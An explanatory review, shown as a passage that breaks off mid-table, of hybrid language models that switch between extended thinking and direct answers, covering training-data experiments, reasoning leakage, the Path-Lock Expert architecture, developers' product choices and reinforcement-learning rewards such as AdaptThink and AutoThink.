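### Four changes to the training data

If the model learns to switch from examples, better examples should make it switch more reliably. Wang and colleagues tested four changes to the fusion data, using the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how each change affected Qwen's direct answers to MATH500. The last three rows start from the same model, trained on 80,000 shuffled examples with about five thinking examples for every four direct ones.

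| Change | Tokens per direct answer | Direct accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for each mode | 1,086 → 885 | 63.2% → 56.1% |
| Two direct examples for every thinking one | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Thinking examples first, then the mixture | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |

More training data helped most reliably on mathematics. On AIME 2024, training on seven times as many examples cut Qwen's direct answers from 5,654 tokens to 1,293, while accuracy fell from 7% to 5%. But the training questions were all mathematical, and the improvement barely carried over to science, where direct answers on GPQA shrank from 5,503 tokens to 4,583.

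In the second test, each question came with either a thinking response or a direct one, but not both. Qwen's direct answers became shorter at every dataset size. Its accuracy fell by almost nothing with 40,000 examples, but by six or seven points with 20,000 or 80,000. For Llama, the change moved the average length by less than 5% in either direction, so it does not work for every model.

Raising the share of direct examples to two in three made Qwen's answers both shorter and more accurate. Raising it further, to four in five, didn't shorten answers any more on MATH500 and lowered accuracy to 61.2%.

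Models trained on thinking examples first gave the shortest answers and often lost the most accuracy. With 40,000 examples, Qwen's direct score on MATH500 fell from 62.1% to 43.5%. With 20,000, its direct answers on GPQA shrank from 5,503 tokens to 1,404, but its score fell from 39.5% to 26.7%, barely above chance. With 140,000 examples, the loss on MATH500 disappeared for Qwen, though Llama still lost seven points.

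### The interference hypothesis

Wang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of example interfere with each other when they are shuffled together. The long thinking examples could outweigh the short direct ones, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes the same risk. The model also has to learn how to reason and when to reason at the same time. If it learns long reasoning first, the second phase mainly has to teach it when to reason at length. Wang and colleagues call this the interference hypothesis and acknowledge that they have not tested it.

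*Path-Lock Expert* expresses the idea mathematically. Training tries to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives little probability to the example responses. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that would raise it fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g<sub>D</sub> and g<sub>T</sub> be the gradients for the direct and thinking examples, π<sub>D</sub> and π<sub>T</sub> the two shares of the mixture, and η the size of the training step. After one small step on the mixture, the loss on direct examples changes by approximately

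$$-\eta\left(\pi_D \lVert g_D \rVert^2 + \pi_T\, g_D \cdot g_T\right)$$

The first term always lowers the loss. The second raises it if the two gradients point in opposing directions, because their dot product is then negative. The step does net harm to the direct mode when

$$g_D \cdot g_T < -\frac{\pi_D}{\pi_T}\lVert g_D \rVert^2$$

If the two shares are equal and the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the direct mode gets worse whenever the thinking gradient is larger. Long thinking examples make this more likely if the training loss is summed over tokens.

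The formula shows that interference is possible, but neither paper reports measuring whether the gradients of a real model oppose each other this strongly. In the data experiments, a larger share of direct examples did shorten direct answers, as the hypothesis predicts. But leakage also fell when the dataset grew and the proportions stayed the same, so an unfavourable balance does not stop the model from learning the direct mode, though it may slow the learning down. Interference also does not easily explain why training on thinking first made direct answers so much less accurate. If the second phase had simply given the direct mode a clearer signal, its accuracy should have held steady or improved.

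### A recipe that shortens answers and loses science questions

Wang and colleagues combined two of the changes in a recipe that uses 140,000 examples and trains on thinking first. Despite the earlier result, they kept both kinds of response for each question, because using each question only once would have made the dataset smaller. They compared the recipe with the 80,000-example mixture and with the chat model before any of this training. All the figures are for direct answers.

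| Model | MATH500: accuracy | MATH500: tokens | MMLU-STEM: accuracy | MMLU-STEM: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 75.42% | 641 | 66.25% | 427 |
| 80,000 examples, shuffled | 63.16% | 1,086 | 80.97% | 2,014 |
| 140,000 examples, thinking first | 63.60% | 586 | 60.61% | 957 |

On MATH500, the recipe nearly halves the length of direct-mode output without changing accuracy, and the number of reflection words falls from 5,917 to 522. Most of the reduction in length comes from the larger dataset, since training on 140,000 shuffled examples already brings the length down to 776 tokens. Accuracy in thinking mode hardly changes.

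On MMLU-STEM, the recipe lowers the direct mode's score by 20 points, to below that of the original chat model, although the abstract says that accuracy is maintained in both modes. Before the change, the "direct" answers on this test contained nearly half as many reflection words as the thinking responses and scored almost as well. The model had largely been reasoning outside the think block. When the recipe suppressed this reasoning, the direct mode lost most of the benefit.

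The grading problems that cast doubt on this exam's thinking-mode scores may account for part of the drop. The original model's scores are also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives its MATH500 score as 59.94%, not 75.42%. It is therefore unclear whether the recipe made direct answers to mathematics problems worse.

### Leakage as a source of accuracy

Leakage may therefore be what makes a direct mode accurate on hard questions. The matched comparison of hybrid and direct-only models also suggests this. On MATH500, the hybrid's direct mode scored 77.4% with 2,971 tokens per answer, and the direct-only model scored 53.1% with 430. On AIME 2024, the direct-only model scored 2.3%, and the hybrid's direct mode scored 23.3% with 5,744 tokens, according to the first version of the paper by Wang and colleagues. The main table of the current version gives the hybrid 5% with 854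 tokens, but those figures match the ones for the 140,000-example recipe, and an appendix still has the original figures.

Long answers could correlate with high scores even if the extra text doesn't help, so Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested for causation by intervening inside three hybrid models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and MiniCPM4.1-8B). As a model processes text, each layer passes on a list of numbers, called its activations. Liu and Honavar averaged the activations at one middle layer in each mode and calculated the difference between the two averages. They then ran the models in direct mode and added a multiple of this difference at every token, leaving the weights and the empty think block unchanged.

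The models began to reason in their visible answers, using reflection words almost as often as in thinking mode. Their accuracy on 120 contest problems rose, closing roughly 70% of the gap between the two modes. As a control, Liu and Honavar pushed the activations in a direction derived from the clean solutions that the models write after thinking, but this brought no comparable gain.

The experiment shows that reasoning in the visible answer can greatly improve accuracy, at least in contest mathematics. It is weaker evidence about ordinary leakage, because the strongest pushes moved the activations by up to twice the normal difference between the modes. It remains unknown how much of an unmodified model's direct score comes from leaked reasoning.

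### Path-Lock Expert: separate weights for each mode

If interference in shared weights causes leakage, giving each mode some weights of its own should reduce the leakage. Path-Lock Expert, published in April 2026, is based on this idea. In each layer of a language model, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's activations separately. Path-Lock Expert duplicates only the feed-forward network.

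1. Take a trained model and make a second copy of the feed-forward network in every layer. The copies start out identical, so the model's answers don't change yet.
2. Assign one copy to thinking mode and the other to direct mode. Everything else, including attention, remains shared.
3. When a prompt arrives, find the last /think or /no_think flag in it. This flag selects one copy in every layer, and the choice holds for the whole answer.
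4. Fine-tune on examples of both modes. A thinking example changes the thinking copy and the shared parts, and leaves the direct copy alone. The reverse holds for a direct example.

If h stands for a token's activations after attention, the layer's output is

$$h + \mathrm{MLP}_r(\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

where MLP<sub>r</sub> is the feed-forward copy for mode r and norm rescales the activations. Many larger models also have several feed-forward networks per layer, called experts, but they use a trained router to choose among them for each token. Here the flag makes the choice, so no router needs training.

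The model needs about 1.67 times as much storage for its weights, compared with twice as much for two separate models. The computation per token is unchanged because only one copy runs. However, both kinds of example still change the shared attention weights, so some interference remains possible.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 27,000 thinking and 27,000 direct examples. A larger Qwen3 model wrote the direct answers, and the researchers discarded any that were wrong, too long or contained reflection words. For comparison, they trained a standard model with the thinking-first method. The table shows direct-mode results for both trained models, and for Qwen3-4B-Instruct before fine-tuning.

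| Test | Standard: accuracy | Standard: tokens | Path-Lock: accuracy | Path-Lock: tokens | Before training: accuracy | Before training: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.33% | 8,665 | 44.67% | 4,101 | 63.33% | 9,932 |
| MATH500 | 83.28% | 1,040 | 82.36% | 702 | 94.52% | 1,813 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.96% | 2,514 | 45.86% | 736 | 42.32% | 445 |
| MMLU-STEM | 86.71% | 264 | 86.61% | 180 | 87.54% | 296 |

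On AIME, Path-Lock Expert raised direct accuracy by nine points and halved the length of direct answers, while reflection words fell from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer. Its thinking mode scored 61.33%, compared with 60.00% for the standard model. The gain in direct accuracy is less certain than the drop in length. The scores are consistent with five answers to each of the 30 problems, which would mean 67 correct direct answers out of 150 instead of 53. In that case, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 5.6 points.

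The clearest sign that some of the leaked reasoning is unnecessary comes from GPQA, where Path-Lock Expert matched the standard model's accuracy with less than a third of the tokens. On MATH500 and MMLU-STEM, it wrote about a third less text and lost at most one point of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues report an even larger gain for Qwen2.5-7B, from 3.3% to 26.0% on AIME with only slightly longer answers. The standard model's MATH500 figures are identical to those in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, where the models trained on a different set of examples, so it is unclear whether the two models in this comparison trained on the same data. If they did, the gain would be good evidence that a direct mode can be both short and accurate.

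### What the split model inherits

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had no thinking mode, but its answers were long. It averaged 9,932 tokens on AIME and scored 63.33%, about the same accuracy as the thinking mode of the hybrids trained from it. By the length measure, this "direct-only" model reasons more than the hybrid Qwen3-4B in direct mode, which averaged 4,636 tokens in one test. Splitting the weights made the answers much shorter but lowered accuracy by nearly 19 points on AIME and 12 on MATH500. Path-Lock Expert achieves a better trade-off between length and accuracy than standard training, but does not eliminate it.

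The count of reflection words may be low because the researchers had removed those words from the direct training examples, which could have taught the model to avoid the words without giving up the reasoning. The standard model trained on the same filtered examples and still used the words often, so filtering cannot explain the whole difference. But when Wang and colleagues applied their method to the hybrid Qwen3-4B, reflection words on AIME fell from 2.54 to 0.39 per direct answer, while the answers did not get shorter. Direct accuracy nearly doubled, from 20.67% to 40.0%. Accuracy in thinking mode stayed about the same, but responses grew from 11,596 tokens to 31,733.

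When training started from the pretrained Qwen3-4B, which had no chat or reasoning training, the direct mode scored only 3.33% on AIME with 1,244 tokens. A separate model trained only on the direct examples scored 4.70%. The architecture and the direct examples were therefore not enough to make the direct mode accurate. The higher scores depended on abilities the starting model already had.

In another test, a stronger model rewrote full chains of reasoning as brief answers with most of the working removed, and Wang and colleagues trained Path-Lock Expert's direct mode on those. Direct accuracy fell from 40.0% to 3.3% on AIME and from 80.8% to 64.3% on MATH500. They present this as evidence that their original gains did not come from imitating the teacher's style. The fall also suggests that a direct mode needs room for working to solve hard problems. However, the shorter examples may not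 be the only cause, because the two runs may have started from different models. The caption names the pretrained model as the starting point, but the scores before the change match those of the hybrid.

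## One model or two: what developers have shipped

Developers disagree on whether one model should handle both direct answers and extended thinking. Alibaba's Qwen team released hybrid models in April 2025 but returned to separate ones three months later. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, also released hybrids, as did the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek. By late 2026, the newest models from the leading American developers mostly adjusted their amount of thinking automatically, while users set a general level of effort. Several of the strongest models did not let users turn thinking off.

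### Five kinds of control

An on-off switch is the simplest control. If the switch controls a single model, developers have to train that model in both modes, usually through thinking mode fusion. But a switch can also choose between two models. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) describes trying a new Qwen thinking model by selecting a "reasoning" option on the company's chat site. Qwen had released the direct-answering version as a separate model the day before.

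A token budget limits how long a model may think. Software can enforce the budget from outside, as it does for Qwen3 by closing the think block at the limit, and the model then needs no special training. Google's Gemini 2.5 models use a softer budget. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google's guide for software developers, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens, and 0 turns thinking off. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts 128 to 32,768, so it always thinks a little. Google warns that a model may overrun its budget, which a hard cut-off would prevent, so the budget seems to be guidance that the model has learned to follow approximately.

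Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also let customers cap the total output, including thinking. The model doesn't adjust its output to fit the cap. If it reaches the cap while still thinking, the customer pays for the tokens and may get no answer. OpenAI advises developers who are new to its reasoning models to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

Effort levels replace the number with a label such as low, medium or high. The model has to learn several amounts of reasoning instead of two, and a higher level should bring better answers as well as longer ones. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that, besides thinking, effort affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks, and how far it gets through a task before consulting the user. A test that compares Claude at low and high effort therefore changes several things at once.

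A router sends each request to one of several models. Developers can train those models separately, which avoids interference between modes in shared weights, but the router needs a way to recognise hard requests. Moving a conversation from one model to another can also lose earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that if a router moves a conversation from Fable 5.2 to an older model, the older model doesn't receive Fable's thinking. Its first response after the move may be slower and more expensive. OpenAI's models can reuse earlier reasoning only from their own family, so GPT-5.6 models can share it with each other but not with GPT-5.5.

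With automatic choice, the model decides whether to think and for how long, and it may skip thinking on simple requests. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* recommends this approach for work that mixes trivial and complex requests. Automatic choice is the hardest option to train, since the model has to learn which questions benefit from thinking as well as how to answer with and without it.

Most current products combine these controls. At every effort level, OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, so the user sets roughly how much the model reasons and the model adjusts the amount for each question.

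### Why Qwen split its models

In his March 2026 essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Junyang Lin, the Qwen team's former lead, writes that many on the team originally imagined one model with both modes and several levels of effort. Ideally, it would also work out from the prompt how much reasoning a question needed. Qwen3 achieved part of this in April 2025, with a switch and a thinking budget.

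In July the team changed course and released updated models in pairs, with an Instruct model for direct answers and a Thinking model for extended reasoning. Their names end in 2507, for the year and month. The pairs came in two sizes, 30 billion and 235 billion weights. Willison, who wrote about the releases as they appeared, called the split a reversal of April's design.

Lin's technical explanation is that the two modes require opposed behaviour. A good instruct model is direct and brief, keeps to the requested format and responds quickly. A good thinking model spends more tokens on hard problems, explores alternatives and keeps a long argument coherent. Giving one model a template and a switch for both modes is fairly easy. Lin considers the data the hard part, because examples that teach one behaviour can undermine the other. Without careful data selection, the thinking becomes "noisy,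 bloated, or insufficiently decisive", and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. Lin admits that the team did not get everything right when it tried to merge the modes and improve its training data at the same time.

The essay contains no measurements, so the published experiments are the best check on its account. The leakage in those experiments supports the essay's account of direct answers. There is less support for the idea that merging damages the thinking mode, where most of the measured losses were small. However, the experiments mostly scored final answers to mathematics and science questions, so they could miss bloated reasoning that still reaches the right answer, or a failure to keep to a customer's format.

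Lin's commercial explanation is that many customers used direct answers for large batches of routine work, such as rewriting text, labelling items or extracting data from documents. They wanted low cost, high speed and predictable behaviour, and a merged model had no obvious benefit for them. Separate product lines also let the teams work on the data and training problems of each mode more cleanly.

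The commercial case for separate models depends partly on how well hybrids answer directly. A hybrid and an instruct model of the same size and design cost about the same to run per token, so a customer who never uses thinking loses by choosing the hybrid only if its direct answers are longer or worse. Leakage tends to make them longer. If better training made a hybrid's direct answers as short and reliable as an instruct model's, these customers would have little reason to prefer separate models.

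The split into two separately trained models made it harder for researchers to measure what thinking adds. Willison gave both of the 30-billion-weight models the same two tasks. The thinking model drew a worse picture of a pelican riding a bicycle but did better at programming a Space Invaders game. One attempt at each task is only anecdotal evidence. Even a large test of this pair would mix the effect of thinking with the effects of every other difference in their training, whereas a hybrid model can be compared in both modes with the same weights.

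### The developers who kept one model

Other developers chose hybrids in the same year. As Lin recounts, Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model that could give ordinary responses or use extended thinking, with a token budget for API customers. The company argued that reasoning should be built into a model rather than handled by a separate one. Zhipu presented GLM-4.5 as a hybrid that combined reasoning, programming and agent work. DeepSeek later released V3.1, a hybrid with "Think" and "Non-Think" modes. SK Telecom's A.X models are also hybrids.

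Keeping both modes in one model is practical for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Some steps need careful planning and others are routine, which Anthropic gives as a reason to let the model choose how much to reason. Claude 4 could already think between its uses of tools. If the two modes were separate models, an agent would have to pass its work back and forth between them and might lose earlier reasoning each time.

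Changing modes can be awkward even within one model. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, Claude stays in one thinking mode for a whole turn, including all tool calls and their results. Customers can change the mode between turns, but this invalidates the prompt cache, which stores work already done on earlier text, so the system has to process that text again. With OpenAI's GPT-6 models, an application can now raise the effort for a difficult step and lower it for a routine one without losing the cache, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

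Lin still describes the original plan for a single model as the right direction, but criticizes models that contain both modes and behave like "two awkwardly stitched personalities". In Lin's view, a good merge would offer a smooth range of effort, and the model would ideally choose the amount itself. Lin also calls Anthropic's approach a useful corrective because it shaped thinking around programming and agent work, where a longer chain of reasoning is not automatically better. By Lin's standard for a good merge, the effort levels and automatic choice that Anthropic and OpenAI later adopted come closer than Qwen3's two modes did.

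### Turning thinking off in late 2026

The table shows whether API customers can still turn thinking off in recent models from the three largest American developers. It is based on the developers' own documentation, and the Gemini rows follow the list in Google's *Gemini thinking* as of October 2026.

| Developer | Models | Can users turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
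| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the thinking before an answer, and only at high effort or below |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | No; the lowest level is "low" |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Not with certainty; the lowest level is "minimal" |

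Claude Sonnet 5.5 is an intermediate case. Its lowest setting removes the thinking before an answer, but the model still writes short progress updates between tool calls. If a request involves no tools, the response contains only the answer, so Sonnet 5.5 still has a direct mode for ordinary questions.

For most requests, Google's "minimal" thinking level works as if thinking were off. Google does not guarantee this, however, and the model may still reason briefly about a complex task, so a researcher who needs answers without any thinking could not rely on it.

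Several developers removed the setting that turns thinking off when they updated a model. Claude Opus 5 accepted the setting at high effort or below, but Opus 5.5 does not accept it at any effort level. GPT-6.1 Sol also rejects the setting, which GPT-6 Sol accepts. Gemini 3.6 Flash has the "minimal" level, but 3.7 Flash returns an error if a customer requests it.

OpenAI had gone in the opposite direction a few versions earlier. According to Microsoft's documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, developers could not turn reasoning off in OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI made "none" the default in GPT-5.1. OpenAI returned the default to medium effort in GPT-5.5 but still offered "none" in GPT-5.6. With so many changes in a short time, the present arrangement may not last.

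Anthropic has also changed whether its models think by default. On nearly all models up to Claude Opus 4.8, thinking was off unless the customer asked for it. From Claude 5 onwards it is on by default, and customers can't always turn it off. Token budgets have mostly gone as well. Claude Opus 4.5 took a budget, Opus 4.6 accepts one but Anthropic advises against it, and Opus 4.7 rejects it. Google likewise recommends thinking levels instead of budgets from Gemini 3 onwards. Levels may suit customers better because few know how many tokens a problem needs.

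Fable 5.2 does not accept the off setting, but it can still give a direct answer. It always runs with automatic choice, so the model decides whether a request needs any thinking. Customers can no longer force a direct answer, and asking for one in the prompt does not reliably work either. Anthropic reports in its migration guide that the previous version, Fable 5.1, usually followed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". In the company's tests, such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking when effort was set to medium or higher. Anthropic tells customers to delete these lines and lower the effort level instead.

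The off setting has survived mainly on lighter and cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. This fits the demand that Lin describes. OpenAI recommends "none" for voice applications, quick information retrieval and classification, where speed matters more than depth. Google's examples of requests that need no thinking include asking where a company was founded and checking whether an email asks for a meeting. Customers with millions of such requests have good reason to choose a cheap model anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore have partly recreated Qwen's split, with lighter models for customers who want direct answers and stronger models that determine whether to think.

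### What these decisions reveal about capability

Documentation of this kind lists the requests a service accepts and contains almost nothing about training. An effort level might be an instruction the model has learned to interpret, a limit applied by software, or some combination, and customers see the same menu in each case. A hybrid product therefore need not run on one set of weights trained by fusion, as the "reasoning" option on Qwen's chat site illustrates.

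Anthropic's reason for removing the off setting is just as unclear. Direct answers may have become noticeably worse than thinking ones, or automatic choice may have worked well enough to make the setting unnecessary. Faults in the direct mode are another possible reason. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5, with thinking turned off, sometimes writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the tool never runs, and may include internal tags in its visible answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the customer has also asked for output in JSON, a standard data format. These faults resemble leakage, in that turning thinking off disturbs the visible output. They could persuade a developer to drop the direct mode even if its answers were otherwise good, but Anthropic does not say whether they influenced its decision.

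Qwen's split is weak evidence that fusion itself harms a model. The team was also revising its training data at the time, so if the July models were better than the April hybrids, the new data could be the reason. A fair test would train both a hybrid and a separate pair on the new data, but the team has not published such a test. Lin's account shows that experienced developers found merging difficult, but not how much accuracy a well-made hybrid must lose.

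Conversely, a hybrid's good performance shows only that combining the two modes did not prevent it. The same model might have scored a little higher if it had been trained only to think, and customers have no thinking-only version to compare it with. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are even less informative on this point because neither offers a direct mode that users can select.

Outsiders also cannot ask these two models the same questions with thinking on and off, which is the most basic experiment. Comparing effort levels is a poor substitute because low effort still permits thinking. The developers also hide the reasoning. Anthropic provides at most a summary written by a different model, and may refuse requests that try to draw the reasoning out in the answer. Google also offers summaries, and OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning hidden. OpenAI and Google report how many tokens a model used for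 thinking, so outsiders can measure its length, but they cannot count reflection words in the original text. Comparing the modes directly, or changing the training to see what happens, requires a model with downloadable weights and a working switch, which is why so much of the research still uses the Qwen3 hybrids of April 2025.

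## Rewards that teach a model when to think

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose between direct answers and extended thinking if the reward slightly favours direct answers. On mathematics, the best-known methods cut output by about 40% to 55% with little change in accuracy, but part of this reduction comes from shorter thinking rather than skipped thinking. On hard problems, at least one recent model chose when to think no better than chance. Researchers rarely check whether a trained model still thinks as well as before when it is forced to think.

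### What correctness and length rewards leave out

A reward based only on correctness doesn't encourage a model to use fewer tokens. If thinking leads to correct answers even slightly more often than answering directly, training favours it, however many extra tokens it uses. A model that always thinks also never produces a direct answer for training to reward. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a reasoning model with ordinary GRPO, and the model's answers to MATH500 shrank only to about 3,500 tokens before growing again.

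The obvious remedy is to reduce the reward for longer answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form, in which a correct answer of length l gets a reward of 1 − γl and a wrong one gets 0. Suppose γ is 0.05 per thousand tokens, and all four answers in a GRPO group are correct, three with 2,000 tokens and one with 10,000. The rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, so the short answers get an advantage of +0.5 and the long one gets −1.5. Training then makes the long chain of reasoning less likely, even though it is correct. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can push a model towards not thinking at all.

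If only the long answer is correct, as often happens on a hard question, its advantage is +1.5 with or without the length penalty, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. The penalty harms performance on hard questions indirectly, when the model carries over a habit of brevity from easy ones. Penalising the length of wrong answers as well is riskier. When every answer in a group is wrong, they differ only in length, so training favours giving up early.

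Experiments partly support the worry. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed penalty on every reasoning step severely lowered accuracy on AIME. But in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), He, Zhou and colleagues found that length hardly affects accuracy on questions a model almost never solves. In their tests of Qwen3 models, length mattered mainly on questions the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, where accuracy peaked near the average length of a correct answer. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a length penalty on both correct and wrong answers. As its answers became shorter, accuracy improved on many questions it had solved in 25% to 50% of attempts. Training with the same reward became unstable on Qwen3-4B, whose wrong answers eventually grew longer again.

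A length penalty can also vary with difficulty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by the problem's success rate raised to a power, so the model loses less reward for thinking at length on problems it rarely solves. This controls how long the model thinks, but the model still thinks before every answer. A model that can skip thinking needs a reward that compares thinking with answering directly.

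### AdaptThink's bonus for answering directly

Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, published AdaptThink in May 2025. They had given a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model an empty think block and found that, on the three easiest of MATH500's five levels, it was about as accurate as with thinking. They therefore wanted the model to answer directly as often as possible without becoming less accurate overall:

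$$\max_\theta \Pr(\text{direct}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_\theta] \ge \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{ref}}]$$

Here R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "ref" marks the original model. To train on this goal, they replaced the constraint with a weight λ on any change in accuracy. Dividing by λ and writing δ for 1/λ gives each answer y to question x the advantage

$$A(x,y) = \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{direct}] + R(x,y) - \bar R_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

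The first term is a bonus δ for answering directly, whether or not the answer is correct. The last term is the reference accuracy, the original model's average score on that question over 16 answers sampled before training. GRPO would use the current group's average instead.

The original model almost never answers directly, so the method sets the first token of each practice answer. In half of them, this token is the closing think tag, which puts the answer in direct mode. In the other half, it is a word that usually starts long reasoning, such as "Alright". The model writes the rest freely. The training formula corrects for the first token being forced.

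The rule that the model learns follows from the average reward. Let a<sub>T</sub> and a<sub>D</sub> be its accuracy on one question in thinking and direct mode, and p its probability of answering directly. The average advantage is

$$J(p) = p\,(a_D + \delta) + (1-p)\,a_T - \bar R_{\text{ref}}$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = \delta - (a_T - a_D)$$

Raising p pays whenever the slope is positive, so direct mode wins if thinking's accuracy advantage on that question is below δ. The reference accuracy drops out because it is the same for both modes. (Zhang and colleagues add a second condition, that a<sub>D</sub> + δ must also exceed the reference accuracy. At the start of training this is practically the same condition, because the original model always thinks.)

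With their main setting of δ = 0.05:

- On an easy question, thinking is right 95% of the time and a direct answer 93%. The gap of 0.02 is below δ. Direct mode scores 0.93 + 0.05 = 0.98 against 0.95, so training favours it.
- On a hard question, the accuracies are 60% and 20%. The gap of 0.40 is far above δ. Direct mode scores 0.25 against 0.60, so training favours thinking.

The original goal didn't allow accuracy to fall, but with a fixed δ the model can give up as much as five percentage points of accuracy on each question it answers directly. The bonus is also the same however many tokens a direct answer saves. AdaptThink rewards thinking where it helps, which isn't always on the hardest questions. When the model can hardly ever solve a question in either mode, the accuracy gap between the modes is close to zero, so the rule favours a direct answer.

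### What AdaptThink saves, and what the bonus costs

Zhang and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 40,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 and AIME 2024.

| Model and test | Accuracy: original → trained | Average tokens: original → trained | Share answered with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
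| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.0% → 83.1% | 978 → 480 | 13.1% |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 80.6% → 82.0% | 4,887 → 1,782 | 23.2% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.4% → 31.0% | 12,073 → 6,679 | 59.6% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 87.9% → 91.0% | 682 → 309 | 0.4% |
| 7B, MATH500 | 90.2% → 92.0% | 3,674 → 1,875 | 23.4% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.5% → 55.6% | 10,306 → 8,599 | 93.7% |

Averaged over the tests, output length fell by 53% for the 1.5B model and 40% for the 7B model. Both models think more often on harder tests, and within MATH500 the share of problems they think on rises with difficulty. Little extended thinking leaks into the direct answers. Words such as "wait" appear in 4.2% of the 7B model's direct answers, up from 0.9% before training, and the 1.5B model shows no increase.

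The higher accuracy does not come from the bonus. Zhang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with other values of δ:

| δ | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 thinking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0% | 34.8% | 9,279 | 99.8% |
| 0.02 | 83.4% | 31.3% | 8,696 | 78.7% |
| 0.05 | 82.0% | 31.0% | 6,679 | 59.6% |
| 0.1 | 78.2% | 26.7% | 5,301 | 16.5% |

The model scored best when trained with no bonus (δ = 0), and it still answered half of MATH500 directly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics had made it more accurate, and adding the bonus shortened its answers but lost some of that gain. The fairest baseline for δ = 0.05 is therefore the δ = 0 model, which scored four points higher on both tests. With δ = 0.1, the model skipped thinking on most AIME problems, which agrees with the rule, since a model this small seldom solves them in either mode.

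### AutoThink's ellipsis and three stages of reward

AdaptThink has to force the model's first direct answers, whereas *Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gets them with a prompt. Its method, AutoThink, starts the assistant's turn with an opening think tag and an ellipsis ("..."). A distilled DeepSeek model then sometimes closes the think block at once and sometimes reasons at length.

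Before training, a model's choice of whether to think does not depend on the problem's difficulty. Tu and colleagues divided MATH500 into eight difficulty levels, and the 1.5B model skipped thinking at about the same rate on all of them. Asking it to decide by difficulty did not help. Across five mathematics tests, the ellipsis alone shortened output by 30% and lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 44.2%.

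Training then proceeds in three stages, all with the ellipsis in the prompt:

1. A thinking answer earns +1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A direct answer earns +2 if correct and −1 if wrong. An adjustment reduces the rewards of whichever mode fills more than half of the batch, to prevent mode collapse.
2. The adjustment is gone, and the model may write up to 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000. This stage is meant to raise accuracy in both modes.
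3. Correct answers earn slightly less if they are longer than other correct answers to the same question, and wrong answers earn slightly more if they are longer. The aim is to cut waste without discouraging effort on problems the model has not yet solved.

The second-stage rewards imply a different rule from AdaptThink's. Thinking earns a<sub>T</sub> on average, and a direct answer earns 2a<sub>D</sub> − (1 − a<sub>D</sub>) = 3a<sub>D</sub> − 1, so direct mode wins when

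$$a_D > \frac{1 + a_T}{3}$$

AutoThink favours the same mode as AdaptThink in the two earlier examples. Its expected reward on the easy question is 1.79 for a direct answer and 0.95 for thinking, and on the hard question it is −0.40 and 0.60. But if thinking is right 95% of the time and a direct answer only 70%, AutoThink still favours the direct answer, by 1.10 to 0.95, even though it is 25 points less accurate. AdaptThink with δ = 0.05 would favour thinking. On a question the model gets wrong in either mode, AdaptThink favours the direct answer, while AutoThink favours thinking because a wrong direct answer scores −1 and a wrong answer after thinking scores 0.

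Tu and colleagues trained four starting models on the same problems used for AdaptThink. The table compares each model in ordinary thinking mode with its AutoThink version after the third training stage. The averages cover five mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
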